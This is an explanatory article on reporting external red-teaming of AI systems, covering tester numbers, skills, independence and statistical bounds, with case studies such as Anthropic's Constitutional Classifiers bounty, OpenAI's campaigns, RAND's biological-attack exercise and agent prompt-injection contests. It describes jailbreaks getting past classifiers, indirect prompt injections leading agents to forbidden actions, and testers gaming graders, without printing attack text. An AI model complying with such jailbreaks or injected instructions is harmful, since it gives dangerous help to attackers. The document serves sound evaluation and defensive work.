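# Reporting who tested an AI system: red-team numbers, skills and earlier work with the developer

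## What is external red-teaming, and what can its results show?

In AI, red-teaming means trying to make a system fail or behave harmfully, to find its weaknesses or measure its resistance. An external red-teamer is a person or organisation outside the developer's staff who does this work, paid or unpaid. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic bring in external red-teamers before they release a model. They describe the results in a system card (some companies call it a model card or model report), which is a published report on the model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. They present good results as evidence that the model is safe enough to release.

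A safeguard is a measure meant to stop harmful use of a system. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* distinguishes safeguards that stop a user from getting harmful output, those that keep the user out of the system, and those that keep these defences working over time. Typical examples are trained refusals, filters on what users send and what the model returns, identity checks and account bans. A jailbreak is an input or strategy that gets a system to give help its safeguards should block.

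The threat actor is the kind of attacker a safeguard is meant to stop, described by skill, resources and persistence. For instance, *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) designs a test around a "novice" with little or no experience in the relevant field and less than $30,000 to spend. A safeguard that stops this person might not slow down a well-funded criminal group.

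In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) found no agreed meaning for "red-teaming" in AI. They trace the term to the US military, which used it from the 1960s when modelling the Soviet Union's behaviour. The 2023 US executive order on AI defined it as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it similarly, as a search by dedicated people or teams for a system's vulnerabilities, limitations or potential for misuse. Feffer and colleagues object that the executive order's wording leaves open who, apart from the developers, should take part, and with what resources. This omission is serious because the outcome of a red-team test depends on the testers as well as on the system.

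### How OpenAI runs a campaign

OpenAI has used external red-teamers since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons for using outside testers. First, they discover new risks. Testers of GPT-4o's speech features, for example, found that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice. Second, they find ways past existing safeguards. Third, they bring specialist knowledge of subjects such as medicine, law or a region's politics. Fourth, their independence reduces real or perceived conflicts of interest, which strengthens trust in the results. Only the fourth reason concerns how far other people should believe the results, since the first three are about what the company can learn.

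OpenAI uses "campaign" to mean a test of limited scope on one model, system or issue. A campaign starts with threat modelling, in which staff work out what could go wrong and who might cause it. Staff set the first priorities because they have seen the early test results, and they try to ask of each area: "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" The external red-teamers may then expand or refine these priorities.

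The scope of the testing guides the choice of testers. For GPT-4, OpenAI gave priority to natural sciences, cybersecurity and autonomous behaviour. For DALL-E 3, it was more concerned with misleading images and bias, which called for different testers. Testers can be individual experts, academic groups, specialist firms or members of the public competing for prizes. Before releasing GPT-4o, OpenAI worked with more than 100 external red-teamers, who together spoke 45 languages and came from 29 countries, according to its entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*.

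Next OpenAI decides which version of the model the testers get. Ahmad and colleagues describe four possibilities:

- a model before release with no safeguards, which shows what risks the developer has to deal with but tends to be harder to use
- a model before release with some safeguards, such as trained refusals
- a model before release with safeguards on both the model and the surrounding system, though perhaps without account enforcement or monitoring
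- the released product, complete with enforcement and monitoring, which the public can by then use too

A result from one of these versions does not carry over to another. According to OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024), testing an early model without safeguards can reveal new risks but will not necessarily find gaps in safeguards added later.

Testers receive an interface and instructions, which range from an open invitation to explore to a fixed list of areas and threat models. The interface may be direct programming access, which lets testers run many attempts by script, or the ordinary consumer product, which is closest to what real users see. Each tester documents the findings, usually by recording the input and output with a category, a severity rating and the reasons for that rating.

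OpenAI's staff sort these findings by asking whether an existing policy covers each example, whether the model broke it, and whether the policy needs to change. OpenAI then makes repairs. In one DALL-E campaign, red-teamers found a class of requests that got past the defences against sexually explicit images, and OpenAI reinforced those defences before deploying the system.

OpenAI turns red-teamers' findings into automated tests, which is close to retesting, though its list of steps does not include retesting as a separate item. For DALL-E 3, staff used GPT-4 to generate more prompts from the red-teamers' originals, then used a GPT-4 classifier to check that the system refused or rewrote the offending ones. Such tests are easy to repeat. They can show that a repair holds against the original attacks and similar ones, but not how the repaired system would fare against someone using different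 methods.

### Three uses that share one name

Developers use red-teaming for at least three purposes, and the same phrase in a system card can refer to any of them.

One is finding flaws so that the developer can fix them. The product is a list of things that went wrong.

Another purpose is to measure how well safeguards resist attack. The developer wants to make a claim about people who will try to misuse the model after release. For example, a version of Anthropic's safety policy quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) called for red-teaming to demonstrate that threat actors with realistic access and resources were "highly unlikely" to get dangerous help consistently. Even a long list of repaired flaws would not establish this.

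The remaining use is to find out what a model can do without its safeguards. Testers often work with a "helpful-only" model, which the developer has trained to answer any request, including harmful ones. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI had a panel of specialists try their own biology scenarios on such a model and score how much it could help an expert like themselves compared with a novice. If the model cannot do serious harm, the strength of its safeguards matters much less. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes capability evaluations, which assess whether safeguards are necessary, from red-teaming, which assesses whether they are sufficient.

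Not everyone defines red-teaming this way. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) uses "red teaming" only for stress tests of safeguards and calls the biology exercise "expert probing". A year earlier, Ahmad and colleagues had counted work on models without safeguards as red-teaming. The definition from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also includes attempts to draw out a model's harmful capabilities. So a reader who learns that a hundred red-teamers spent months with a model still has to find out whether it had any safeguards to attack.

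### Why a found flaw needs less explanation than a clean result

If a tester gets a chatbot to give help it should have refused and writes down how, the developer's staff can repeat the attempt. If it works again, the flaw is real, and the tester's qualifications, fee and history with the company make almost no difference to that.

A flaw that testers found is still a flaw whoever they were, but their skills and the time they needed affect how alarming it is. A flaw that took a specialist a month to find is less worrying than one a beginner found in ten minutes. The testers and their working conditions also affect which flaws are missing from the list. Feffer and colleagues found that crowdsourced teams with limited time concentrated on areas where attacks succeeded easily, so harder areas may have gone completely untested.

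A clean result is harder to check, because there is no successful attack to repeat. In an invented example, a developer wants to know whether its chatbot's safeguards would stop a patient, experienced criminal from getting help with fraud. It gives the chatbot to twenty office workers for an afternoon, and none of them gets anything useful. It then gives the same chatbot, unchanged, to three people who break AI safeguards for a living, and two of them succeed within the fortnight they are given.

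After the first test the developer could have published the sentence "no tester succeeded", and it would have been true. It would also have been close to worthless as evidence about the criminal. **"No tester succeeded" describes a system and a set of testers together. It supports a claim about real attackers only if the testers resemble those attackers in the ways that matter, or surpass them.**

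Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, offers a way to put numbers on this. Let *q*₁ be the chance that a given team breaks the system if the system is weak, and *q*₀ the chance that the same team breaks it if the system is strong. A failed attempt then multiplies the odds that the system is weak by

(1 − *q*₁) / (1 − *q*₀)

If a team has a 90% chance of breaking a weak system and a 10% chance of breaking a strong one, its failure cuts the odds that the system is weak to a ninth of what they were. If the office workers had a 5% chance against a weak system and a 2% chance against a strong one (these figures are made up), their failure would multiply the odds by 0.97. Anyone who suspected the system was weak before the test should suspect it almost as much afterwards.

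A team with a 90% chance of breaking weak and strong systems alike also provides no evidence about which kind it faced, whether it succeeds or fails. A red team's worth depends on the gap between the two chances, so Kaur thinks a high success rate is a poor measure of it. Kaur's figures are illustrations, and a developer would struggle to estimate *q*₁ and *q*₀ for an actual team, but the formula shows where information about the testers enters the inference. Without some idea of those two numbers, a reader cannot tell whether a clean result is strong evidence or none.

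Clean results can still be useful, as Kaur argues using fixed sets of test prompts. They are informative when harmful answers would be fairly common. A clean run on 520 prompts cuts the odds that the harm rate is 1 in 100 rather than 1 in 200 by a factor of about fourteen. The same run cuts the odds of a rate of 1 in 1,000 rather than 1 in 2,000 by only about 23%. A jailbreak that only a skilled and persistent person would find is a rare failure for everyone else, so their clean results are weak evidence against it.

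### What a claim of resistance has to specify

Clymer and colleagues, who include researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, describe what a developer would have to show about its testers before relying on their failure to get past the safeguards. The testers must be more competent on average than the individual novices the safeguards are meant to stop, with at least the same resources and information and good reason to try hard. The proposed test records how many harmful requests each tester gets the system to fulfil over time, rather than a simple pass or fail. The developer then considers whether a real attacker would be willing to spend that long.

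The testers in this scheme are deliberately stronger than the threat actor. This is sensible, because if they fail, weaker attackers will probably fail too. But when they succeed, the developer still does not know how a novice would have done, although the time the testers needed gives some indication.

It is hard to match a red team to the attackers it represents. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guideline, warns that developers may be unable to simulate the time, infrastructure or niche expertise available to a malicious actor, and that a fully realistic imitation could be dangerous or unethical. CSET, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gives the example of a bank that should provide its red team with lockpicks if it is worried about burglars, or personnel files if it is worried about con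 artists. If the bank equips the team for the wrong threat, the team's failure to get into the vault gives the bank a false sense of security.

Published success rates have the same problem. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) treat an attack success rate (the share of attacks judged successful) as an estimate that is meaningful only under a stated threat model. The threat model must specify what counts as success, which harmful goals the attackers pursue, and the conditions they work under, including their resources and information. A change in any of these can change the rate even if the system stays the same.

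Red-team results also depend on how attacks are scored. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compares eight methods of judging harmfulness on the same model outputs. The choice of method changed the success rate and, in one comparison, which model looked more robust. The experiment used only two models and English prompts from a single dataset, so it shows that such a reversal can happen but not how often. A report that no tester succeeded therefore needs to define success as well as describe the testers.

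### Number, skill, prior engagement and independence

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that expert red-teaming results depend on who does the testing and what resources they receive. Four facts about the testers affect how much confidence a clean result justifies.

The number of testers is the easiest detail to report. More testers can mean more attempts and more variety, but twenty people who all try the same thing add little to what one of them would have shown.

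Skill covers both the ability to get past safeguards and knowledge of the subject, and these often belong to different people. A biologist may recognise a dangerous answer without knowing how to get the system to give one. A tester's profile also includes languages, experience and methods.

Prior engagement means any earlier work, contract, access or shared findings between a red-teamer and the developer. If the developer in the invented example had built its filters around the three professionals' earlier attacks, the professionals' failure would have been weaker evidence of how a stranger would do. Clymer and colleagues have their hypothetical developer train on the red team's queries only through routine patching, so that the safeguards do not "overfit" to the team's strategies.

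Testers are independent if the developer does not influence their selection, pay, methods or publication. External testers are not always independent. In the campaigns that Ahmad and colleagues describe, the testers work outside OpenAI, but OpenAI chooses them, decides which model version they see and writes their instructions.

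## What does the number of red-teamers tell a reader?

A developer that writes "400 experts tested this model" may be counting the people it invited, the people who logged in, or the people who made a serious attempt. Other reports count organisations, hours or attempts. For a single test these figures can differ by a factor of ten or more, and a reader who takes the largest at face value will overestimate the strength of a clean result.

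The number of people invited shows only how many invitations the developer sent. The number of participants includes people who typed one question and left. To count serious attempts, the developer has to choose a rule for what qualifies as serious. The number of organisations doesn't show how many people took part, since a firm may assign two staff or twenty. Hours are a closer measure of effort, but someone has to record or estimate them. The number of attempts is the easiest figure to inflate, because a script can send thousands of variations on one idea.

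### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers programme

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives several of these figures for the same test. Anthropic had built classifiers, separate models that read a user's messages and the chatbot's replies and block harmful content. It wanted to know whether outsiders could find a "universal jailbreak", a strategy that gets past the safeguards on the vast majority of questions in a subject, in this case chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic concentrated on universal jailbreaks because a novice would need reliable answers to a long series of questions to make such a weapon.

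About 800 people applied. The application form asked about their experience and included open-ended questions, and Anthropic had its own model, Claude 3 Opus, score the answers from 1 to 5 for effort, skill and ethics. Anthropic admitted the highest scorers. In all, it invited 405 people, including six it had recruited by other routes.

Fewer than half of them, an estimated 183, became "active". Anthropic counted testers as active if they had sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times, which someone could do in an afternoon.

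The testers tried to get the model to answer ten forbidden questions. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions the jailbreak worked on. An answer passed if it scored at least half as well as a typical answer from a model without safeguards. Testers then learned which of their answers had passed and could usually resubmit once. They sent in 113 reports over about two months. Nine had passing answers to more than six questions, and none had passing answers to all ten. When Anthropic required as much detail as the model without safeguards gave, the best tester got six questions answered across all their reports. Anthropic paid out $95,000.

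The testers spent an estimated 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Staff divided the usage logs into blocks of time and counted every block in which a tester had sent anything. They chose the block length by comparing the totals with the hours that 69 testers reported in a survey. Sharma and colleagues warn that testers may have overstated their hours in the survey, which would make the estimate too high.

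The zero also depends on what Anthropic counted. One report at first seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic traced it to a mistake in how it had deployed the classifiers and left it out of the result. Leaving it out makes sense in a paper about classifiers, but an attacker would not care which part of the system had failed.

The software developer Simon Willison objected to the target on his weblog, because he thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still have revealed worrying gaps. By that standard the programme found many such gaps, since more than 30 reports got a passing answer to the easiest question. But Sharma and colleagues believe that many high-scoring answers were much less useful than their scores suggest, because testers had mostly exploited the grading instead of beating the defences.

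The system under test was also unusually strict. It refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chatbot, far too much for a usable product. The clean result therefore applies to a prototype that Anthropic could not have released as it stood.

### What the public demonstration added

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic then let anyone try to attack a guarded model, this time with eight questions, all about chemical weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), an Anthropic web post with the same title as the paper, describes the results. Nobody got past all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. One of these participants, actually a team of two people, had a universal jailbreak, which the first programme had not produced. Anthropic judged another jailbreak to be borderline universal and the other two not to qualify. It paid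 the four participants $55,000.

| | First programme | Public demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Widest count of people | 405 invited | 13,960 users |
| People counted as serious testers | 183 | 339 |
| Rule for "serious" | at least 15 queries and 3 blocks | passed at least one question |
| Estimated hours | 4,720 | 3,700 for the 339; over 10,000 for everyone |
| Universal jailbreaks | 0 | 1 |

Anthropic used 339 because it wanted to see how the system performed against people with jailbreaking experience. But the rule excludes anyone who tried hard and made no progress, which raises the apparent success rate. Four successes is 1.2% of 339 people but 0.03% of 13,960. Both rates are correct, though the first is about forty times the second.

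The demonstration had more participants and found more than the first test, but the two tests also differed in other ways. In the demonstration, an automated grader told participants whether an answer was good enough, which gave them much quicker feedback than the first group had. Anthropic points out that a real attacker would have no such grader, and that in normal operation the company could have updated the classifiers during the week. The questions and prizes were also different. The demonstration therefore shows that members of the public could find a universal jailbreak under those conditions, but not how much of the difference in results came from the number of participants.

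### The chance of finding a flaw, and what a clean result rules out

Suppose every tester has the same chance *p* of finding a particular flaw, and that one tester's result has no bearing on another's. All *n* testers will miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that at least one of them finds it is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 5% and *n* = 20, the chance that at least one tester finds the flaw is 64%. It would take 59 testers to raise that chance to 95%. If only one tester in a hundred would find the flaw, twenty testers have an 18% chance of finding it.

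Counting inactive testers makes a red team seem more likely to find a flaw than it is. If each tester in Anthropic's first programme had a 1% chance of finding some flaw, the same formula gives about a 2% chance that all 405 testers would miss it, but a 16% chance that the 183 active ones would.

Someone reading a clean result has to work in the other direction. They know that nobody succeeded and want to know how high the success rate could still be. If the rate were *u*, all *n* testers would fail with probability (1 − *u*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *u* gives the 95% upper bound:

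*u* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If all twenty testers fail, the 95% upper bound on the success rate among people like them is 13.9%. At any higher rate, all twenty would fail less than 5% of the time. The developer therefore cannot rule out that about one in seven such people would succeed.

Medical researchers have the same problem when no patient in a small trial suffers a side effect, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the same formula. For groups of more than 30, the bound is close to 3/*n*. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends this shortcut, known as the rule of three, but also advises readers to ask how many patients the researchers studied, for how long, and how thoroughly they looked for side effects. Much the same questions apply to a red-team result.

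The bound is 1.6% for the 183 active testers in Anthropic's first programme, where Anthropic counted no successes. If it had counted the report that exploited its deployment mistake as one success, the bound would have been about 2.6%.

The public demonstration produced one universal jailbreak among 339 people, a rate of 0.3%, which is well below either figure. At that rate, a group of 183 would find none 58% of the time. So even if the systems and testers had been identical in both rounds, it would not have been surprising for the first round to find no universal jailbreak and the second to find one.

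A low success rate per person is also less reassuring after release, when more people are trying. If one person in a thousand could find a universal jailbreak, a group of 183 testers would have about a 17% chance of finding one, but 5,000 users would have more than a 99% chance. Clymer and colleagues note that people with no intention of misusing a model may still find jailbreaks and share them, and a novice could then use them.

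### Testers who share methods

Both formulas assume that the testers are statistically independent, which is different from being independent of the developer. Testers who share an office, use the same tools and swap notes tend to succeed or fail together, so each additional one adds less information.

Kaur applies a standard correction from survey statistics. If *n* testers work in teams of *m*, and ρ is the correlation between the results of people on the same team, they are worth roughly

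*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent testers. When ρ is 0, teammates' results are no more alike than strangers' results. When ρ is 1, teammates always get the same result, so a whole team counts as one person.

If twenty testers work in four teams of five, with a correlation of 0.5 within each team, the divisor is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, so they count as about 6.7 independent testers. With 6.7 in place of 20, the upper bound rises from 13.9% to about 36%, and the chance of finding the 5% flaw drops from 64% to roughly a third.

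The 36% is approximate. Kaur cautions that the correction describes how much results vary and was not designed for this formula. A fuller model, the beta-binomial, lets the success rate vary from team to team and gives a bound of about 29% in this example. Both bounds are at least twice the one calculated from the headcount. If teammates always succeeded or failed together, there would in effect be four testers and the bound would be 53%.

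Kaur suggests that developers estimate ρ from the test itself. This is difficult when every tester fails, because the results don't show whether the testers would have tended to succeed together. A reader then has to guess ρ from other facts, such as whether the testers had the same employer or instructions.

When an organisation's staff share the same tools and ideas, they may count for little more than one independent tester, however many of them take part. In its post, Anthropic thanks Haize Labs, Gray Swan and the UK AI Safety Institute for red-teaming other prototypes, but doesn't give a headcount for any of them. If each organisation's staff worked this way, even thirty people across the three might be closer to three independent testers than to thirty.

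Attempts are even less independent than teammates. Kaur counts a hundred messages from one expert as a single trial if the expert adjusts each message based on the last reply. A second trial would require starting again with a different tester, or at least without the earlier findings.

Mixing up the units can make a result impossible to interpret. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported failures on four of 328 test prompts. Anthropic sampled and scored five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, but did not report how many were harmful. The card therefore gives the failure rate per prompt but not the rate per response, which is what matters to users.

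A later round of testing shows that even a very large number of attempts can establish little. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four versions of Anthropic's classifiers by the number of serious flaws that testers found per thousand queries. A serious flaw here means an attack that gets more than five of eight target questions answered in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Testers found 13 such flaws in 695,000 queries against the oldest design and one in 198,000 against the newest. These rates, 0.019 and 0.005 per thousand, look like a large improvement.

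But the comparison is less precise than the number of queries makes it look, because the newer rate depends on a single flaw. Even if every query were an independent trial, the 95% interval around that rate would run from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand, which includes the older design's rate. The 198,000 queries were sent in an estimated 1,736 hours, or nearly two a minute, so scripts probably sent many of them. The new design may well be stronger, and Cunningham and colleagues have other evidence for this from automated tests.

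### Which attackers the bound covers

The upper bound applies only to people like those who took part. If none of the hobbyists in a test succeed, that result places no upper bound on how often professionals would succeed.

Kaur proves a similar point about test prompts. A clean result on one set of prompts puts no upper bound on the failure rate for a different set, unless there is reason to think the two are alike. Adding more prompts of the same kind does not help. Similarly, if only speakers of a certain language could find a flaw, and none of the testers speak it, recruiting another thousand testers who don't speak it would leave the flaw undiscovered.

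Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that participants in Anthropic's bounty programme sent 569,000 queries to one version of the classifiers, and none of them found a jailbreak that answered every target question in detail close to that of an unguarded model. Expert red-teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the same version, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. A reader who saw only the first result would have underestimated what experts could do. Differences in skill can therefore outweigh a large difference in numbers. A headcount also does not show how many of the testers had attacked the developer's earlier safeguards.

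### Why effort can matter more than headcount

Two hundred people who each try for an hour put in as much time as four people who each try for fifty hours. The larger group is better at finding flaws that are easy to stumble on, because it brings more ideas. But its results don't show what a person might achieve in the fiftieth hour. If the threat actor is prepared to spend weeks on the problem, the four testers are more informative.

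The average time per tester was quite different in Anthropic's two rounds. The 183 active testers spent about 26 hours each, if all the estimated hours were theirs. The 339 people in the demonstration spent about 11 hours each, and the average across all 13,960 users was around 45 minutes. Cunningham and colleagues report that, against a version of the original design, testers found four jailbreaks that worked on every target question, after an average of 27 hours by the testers' own account. Against the next design, only one tester found such a jailbreak, after 100 hours. Someone who stopped after 26 hours, the average for the 183 testers, would have reported that design as unbroken.

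A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and the example by Clymer and colleagues uses effort as its main measure. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents this example as a way to decide what to measure about safeguards and what level is good enough. The method is to estimate how much the safeguards slow an attacker down, and then how many attackers would give up as a result.

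The hypothetical developer first plots a curve of each tester's fulfilled requests over time. The main test leaves out account bans because they would interrupt the testing. Instead, when a tester does something that would have led to a ban, the developer adds time to that tester's total, based on a separate team's measurement of how long it takes to get a new account. The developer then combines the curves and extends them to longer periods.

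The next step converts the delay into risk. For any situation, such as a world with the guarded model or a world without it, the expected harm per year is

*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the expected number of attempts to cause the harm each year, and *D* is the expected damage if one succeeds. The function *f*(*t*) describes how long attackers are willing to spend, and *p*(*t*) is the chance that someone who spends time *t* succeeds. Specialists in the threat estimate all four. The risk the model adds is *R* with the guarded model minus *R* with no model.

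The red team's results affect only *p*(*t*). Suppose an attacker using an unguarded model makes *Q* requests a day, so that *r* requests take *r*/*Q* days. Let *E*(*r*) be the extra time the red team needed to get *r* requests past the safeguards. The attacker then has the same chance of success as before, but reaches it later:

*p*(guarded) at time *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) = *p*(unguarded) at time *r*/*Q*

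In an invented example, an attacker needs 100 answers and can use five a day, so the work takes 20 days with an unguarded model. The red team's curve suggests that getting 100 answers past the safeguards takes another 40 days, for a total of 60. If half of all attackers would persist for 20 days but only one in twenty would persist for 60, the safeguards cut the share who get that far by a factor of ten.

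A developer using this method could accept safeguards that every tester eventually broke, provided they all took longer than attackers would. The number of testers still matters, because a few testers may miss an easy route that someone else would have found. For this reason, Clymer and colleagues ask for a varied team that includes people from a public bounty programme.

They would also continue testing after release, since more people will then be looking for jailbreaks. Their developer commits to fixing a dangerous deployment within a month. In one simulation with example figures, risk rose above the acceptable level three months after a universal jailbreak appeared, so a month would be soon enough in that case.

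Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters and say some of its assumptions are false. For instance, it assumes that attackers would make the same requests in the same order with or without safeguards, and that the AI affects their chances of success only by changing how much time they need. Clymer and colleagues try to choose assumptions that overstate the risk, but overstating it too much can burden developers with false alarms. The method also works badly for harms that require only a few answers or a few days, because a single early success matters a great deal and a developer may have no time to respond.

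## How do the testers' skills and backgrounds change the result?

Fifty hours of testing add the same amount to a red team's total hours whether a professional attacker or a beginner does them, but if the professional finds no problems, that is much better evidence that the system is strong.

Testers can bring at least four kinds of skill:

- Attacking skill is the ability to get an AI system to do what its safeguards should prevent.
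- Subject knowledge, for example of biology or network security, helps a tester ask the questions a real attacker would need answered. It also helps them tell a useful answer from a wrong one.
- Knowledge of a language and culture lets a tester try requests that an outsider would not think of, and recognise insults or stereotypes that an outsider would miss.
- Experience with the particular model means knowing how it tends to respond, what it refuses and when it is worth persisting.

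Someone can have any of these without the others, so a reader learns very little from the word "expert". According to *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge*, a report by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the 54 experts who met for that event in 2024 came from fields such as linguistics, sociology and cultural studies. The people Anthropic invited to attack its Constitutional Classifiers were a different sort of expert. They described their jailbreaking experience to Sharma and colleagues, and ranged from newcomers to full-time bug-bounty hunters, who look for software flaws in return for rewards. Most linguists and bounty hunters probably could not have done each other's work, which for the linguists might include judging whether a joke in Thai was offensive.

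### How widely attacking skill varies

Anthropic ran one of the first large studies of this kind, when chatbots were much weaker than they are now. It paid 324 US crowdworkers to make a chatbot behave badly (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*). The researchers randomly assigned models of several sizes and types to the workers, who made 38,961 attacks on them. After each conversation, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4, and an automated scorer rated how harmful the chatbot's replies had been. By their own ratings, the workers succeeded about 35% of the time.

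About 80% of the attacks came from around 50 workers. The number of attacks does not measure skill, so Ganguli and colleagues also estimated how harmful a reply each worker could typically draw out, adjusting for the model attacked and how harmful the worker's aim was. Some workers were particularly effective and others were not. The workers were anonymous, so the researchers could not check whether background explained any of the difference.

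The study's main comparisons between models held up after the researchers controlled for the spread in testers' ability. If the same mix of people attacks two systems, a reader can learn which one is harder to break without knowing much about the people. But when a developer claims that a single system resists attack, the testers' ability matters a great deal.

The crowdworkers also missed some successful types of attack, which Anthropic's staff found by testing the models informally. None of the workers tried to misuse the models' ability to write code, although the training data included Python programs. Some workers reused one template with small changes, probably because Anthropic paid most workers by the task.

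A more recent contest, run by the security companies HackerOne and Hack The Box, split players even more sharply. It lasted ten days and had 11 challenges, which required players to manipulate an AI system's output or extract data from it. Bozdemir and Bertollo, in *Inside the AI Red Teaming CTF*, report that 504 people registered and 217 took part. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (2025) reports that 72 players, about a third of those who took part, solved every challenge, while many others solved very few. Some of the low scorers may have stopped early, but an average score would still represent very few of the players.

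Nearly everyone (98.2%) completed the introductory task, but only 34.1% completed the last one, which had several steps. So differences in skill show on a well-defended target but may not show on an easy one. When a developer reports that testers found no problems, it is likely to be describing a well-defended system.

Public competitions against AI agents, which are models that can take actions such as sending emails or browsing websites, have a similar imbalance. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), a few skilled participants seem to have had a disproportionate influence on the results. Most of the models faced between 130 and 160 attackers each, and the number of attackers had no clear link to their success rate. The organisers take this as a sign that success rates differed because of the models. This agrees with Ganguli and colleagues' finding that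 comparisons between models can hold even when testers differ widely in skill.

Testers also differ in the methods they know. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a competition in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents to break their rules. Attacks typed directly to the agent succeeded 5.7% of the time, compared with 27.1% for "indirect" attacks, which place instructions in outside material that the agent reads. The gap was wider when the goal was to make the agent take a forbidden action (4.2% and 36.8%). Participants may have used the two methods on tasks of different difficulty, which would account for some of the gap. Even so, a red team that knew only the direct method could have concluded that these agents were fairly secure.

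Skill also matters when the testers are AI models. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025), where AI models acted as the attackers, success rose with the attacking model's general capability and fell as the target's increased.

### Subject knowledge, and RAND's attack-planning exercise

Some of Ganguli and colleagues' crowdworkers asked the chatbot for dangerous chemistry and then rated their own success. The researchers did not know whether these workers could tell a correct answer from nonsense, and suggested asking specialist organisations to test such subjects in future. A tester who knows no chemistry can report a harmless, made-up answer as a serious flaw, or overlook one that would alarm a chemist.

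A 2023 exercise by the research organisation RAND shows how much the make-up of a team can matter. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) tested whether chatbots would help a malicious group plan a biological attack. The exercise measured how useful the models were to attackers more than how well the safeguards worked, although the chatbots did refuse some requests.

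RAND organised researchers into cells of three people, who played the attackers and wrote a plan. Each of the 12 main cells ideally had a strategist, someone who knew biology and someone who knew language models. Every cell had seven weeks and up to 80 hours per person. Four of the main cells had only the internet, and the other eight could also use one of two chatbots.

Eight specialists then scored each plan from 1 to 9, half of them for biological feasibility (*B*) and half for operational feasibility (*O*). RAND combined the two into a viability score, using the geometric mean:

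viability = √(*B* × *O*)

This formula penalises a plan with one weak half. One cell scored 4.50 for operations but only 1.25 for biology, so its viability was 2.37 rather than the ordinary average of 2.88.

Cells with a chatbot scored 0.22 points lower on average than cells without one, a difference that could easily have been chance (*p* = 0.64). Scores varied much more among three extra cells with other backgrounds. Two had operational experience but knew little about biology or language models. They scored 1.25 and 2.12, the lowest and third-lowest of all 15 plans, despite having a chatbot. The third was skilled at jailbreaking but had no background in biology or operations. It scored 5.24, the highest score, just above the best main cell's 5.11.

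There is only weak evidence that skill at jailbreaking makes an attacker more dangerous. RAND added the jailbreaking cell late, after noticing that other cells were struggling to get help from the chatbots. Only four specialists scored that cell's plan, instead of eight, and it never went through the formal discussion in which the scorers explained their reasons and revised their scores. That discussion lowered the other plans' scores by more than 0.50 on average. A similar reduction would have brought the jailbreaking cell's score down to about 4.7, in second place.

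Mouton and colleagues also reviewed the cell's chat logs and talked with its members, and concluded that skill at jailbreaking did not affect the score. The members did well on biology by reading the academic literature carefully, and they did not rely on the chatbot for their plan's central tactics.

RAND concludes more broadly that the make-up of a team probably affected results much more than access to a chatbot did. The study had so few cells of each type that this is suggestive at best. Even so, a result from a small red-team exercise that seems to be about the model may really be about who was on the team.

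The exercise also gives a reason not to let testers judge their own success. One of the main cells told the researchers that it had gotten the information it needed from its chatbot, but its plan received the lowest score of the 12.

### Language, culture and personal experience

For the Singapore challenge, specialists from nine Asian countries tested four models for cultural bias in English and in a regional language such as Hindi, Korean or Thai. More than 300 others took part online. The specialists began by listing the kinds of bias that mattered most in their own countries. India added caste to the standard categories and South Korea added physical appearance, two categories that a red team using a list written in California might not have tested.

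During the half-day event, participants collected 1,335 examples of biased output, 86.1% of which took a single message. IMDA had told them to write as ordinary users would, not as attackers. The figures therefore reflect the bias people might come across in everyday use and don't show how well the models would resist a determined attacker.

Regional languages accounted for 69.4% of the successes and English for 30.6%. IMDA takes this as a sign that safeguards are weaker outside English, though it acknowledges that the testers' command of each language had some influence. The split could also reflect how often participants tried each language. If they made about 70% of their attempts in regional languages, they would have produced the same split even if the safeguards worked equally well in English. Readers need the number of attempts in each language to tell which explanation is right.

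IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes a later round of the challenge, on a different subject, in which more than 80 participants from 14 Asian countries tested applications for leaks of private data. In GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk*, IMDA spokesperson Ramiah warned that guardrails that seem robust in English can fail when users switch language or script, or use regional slang.

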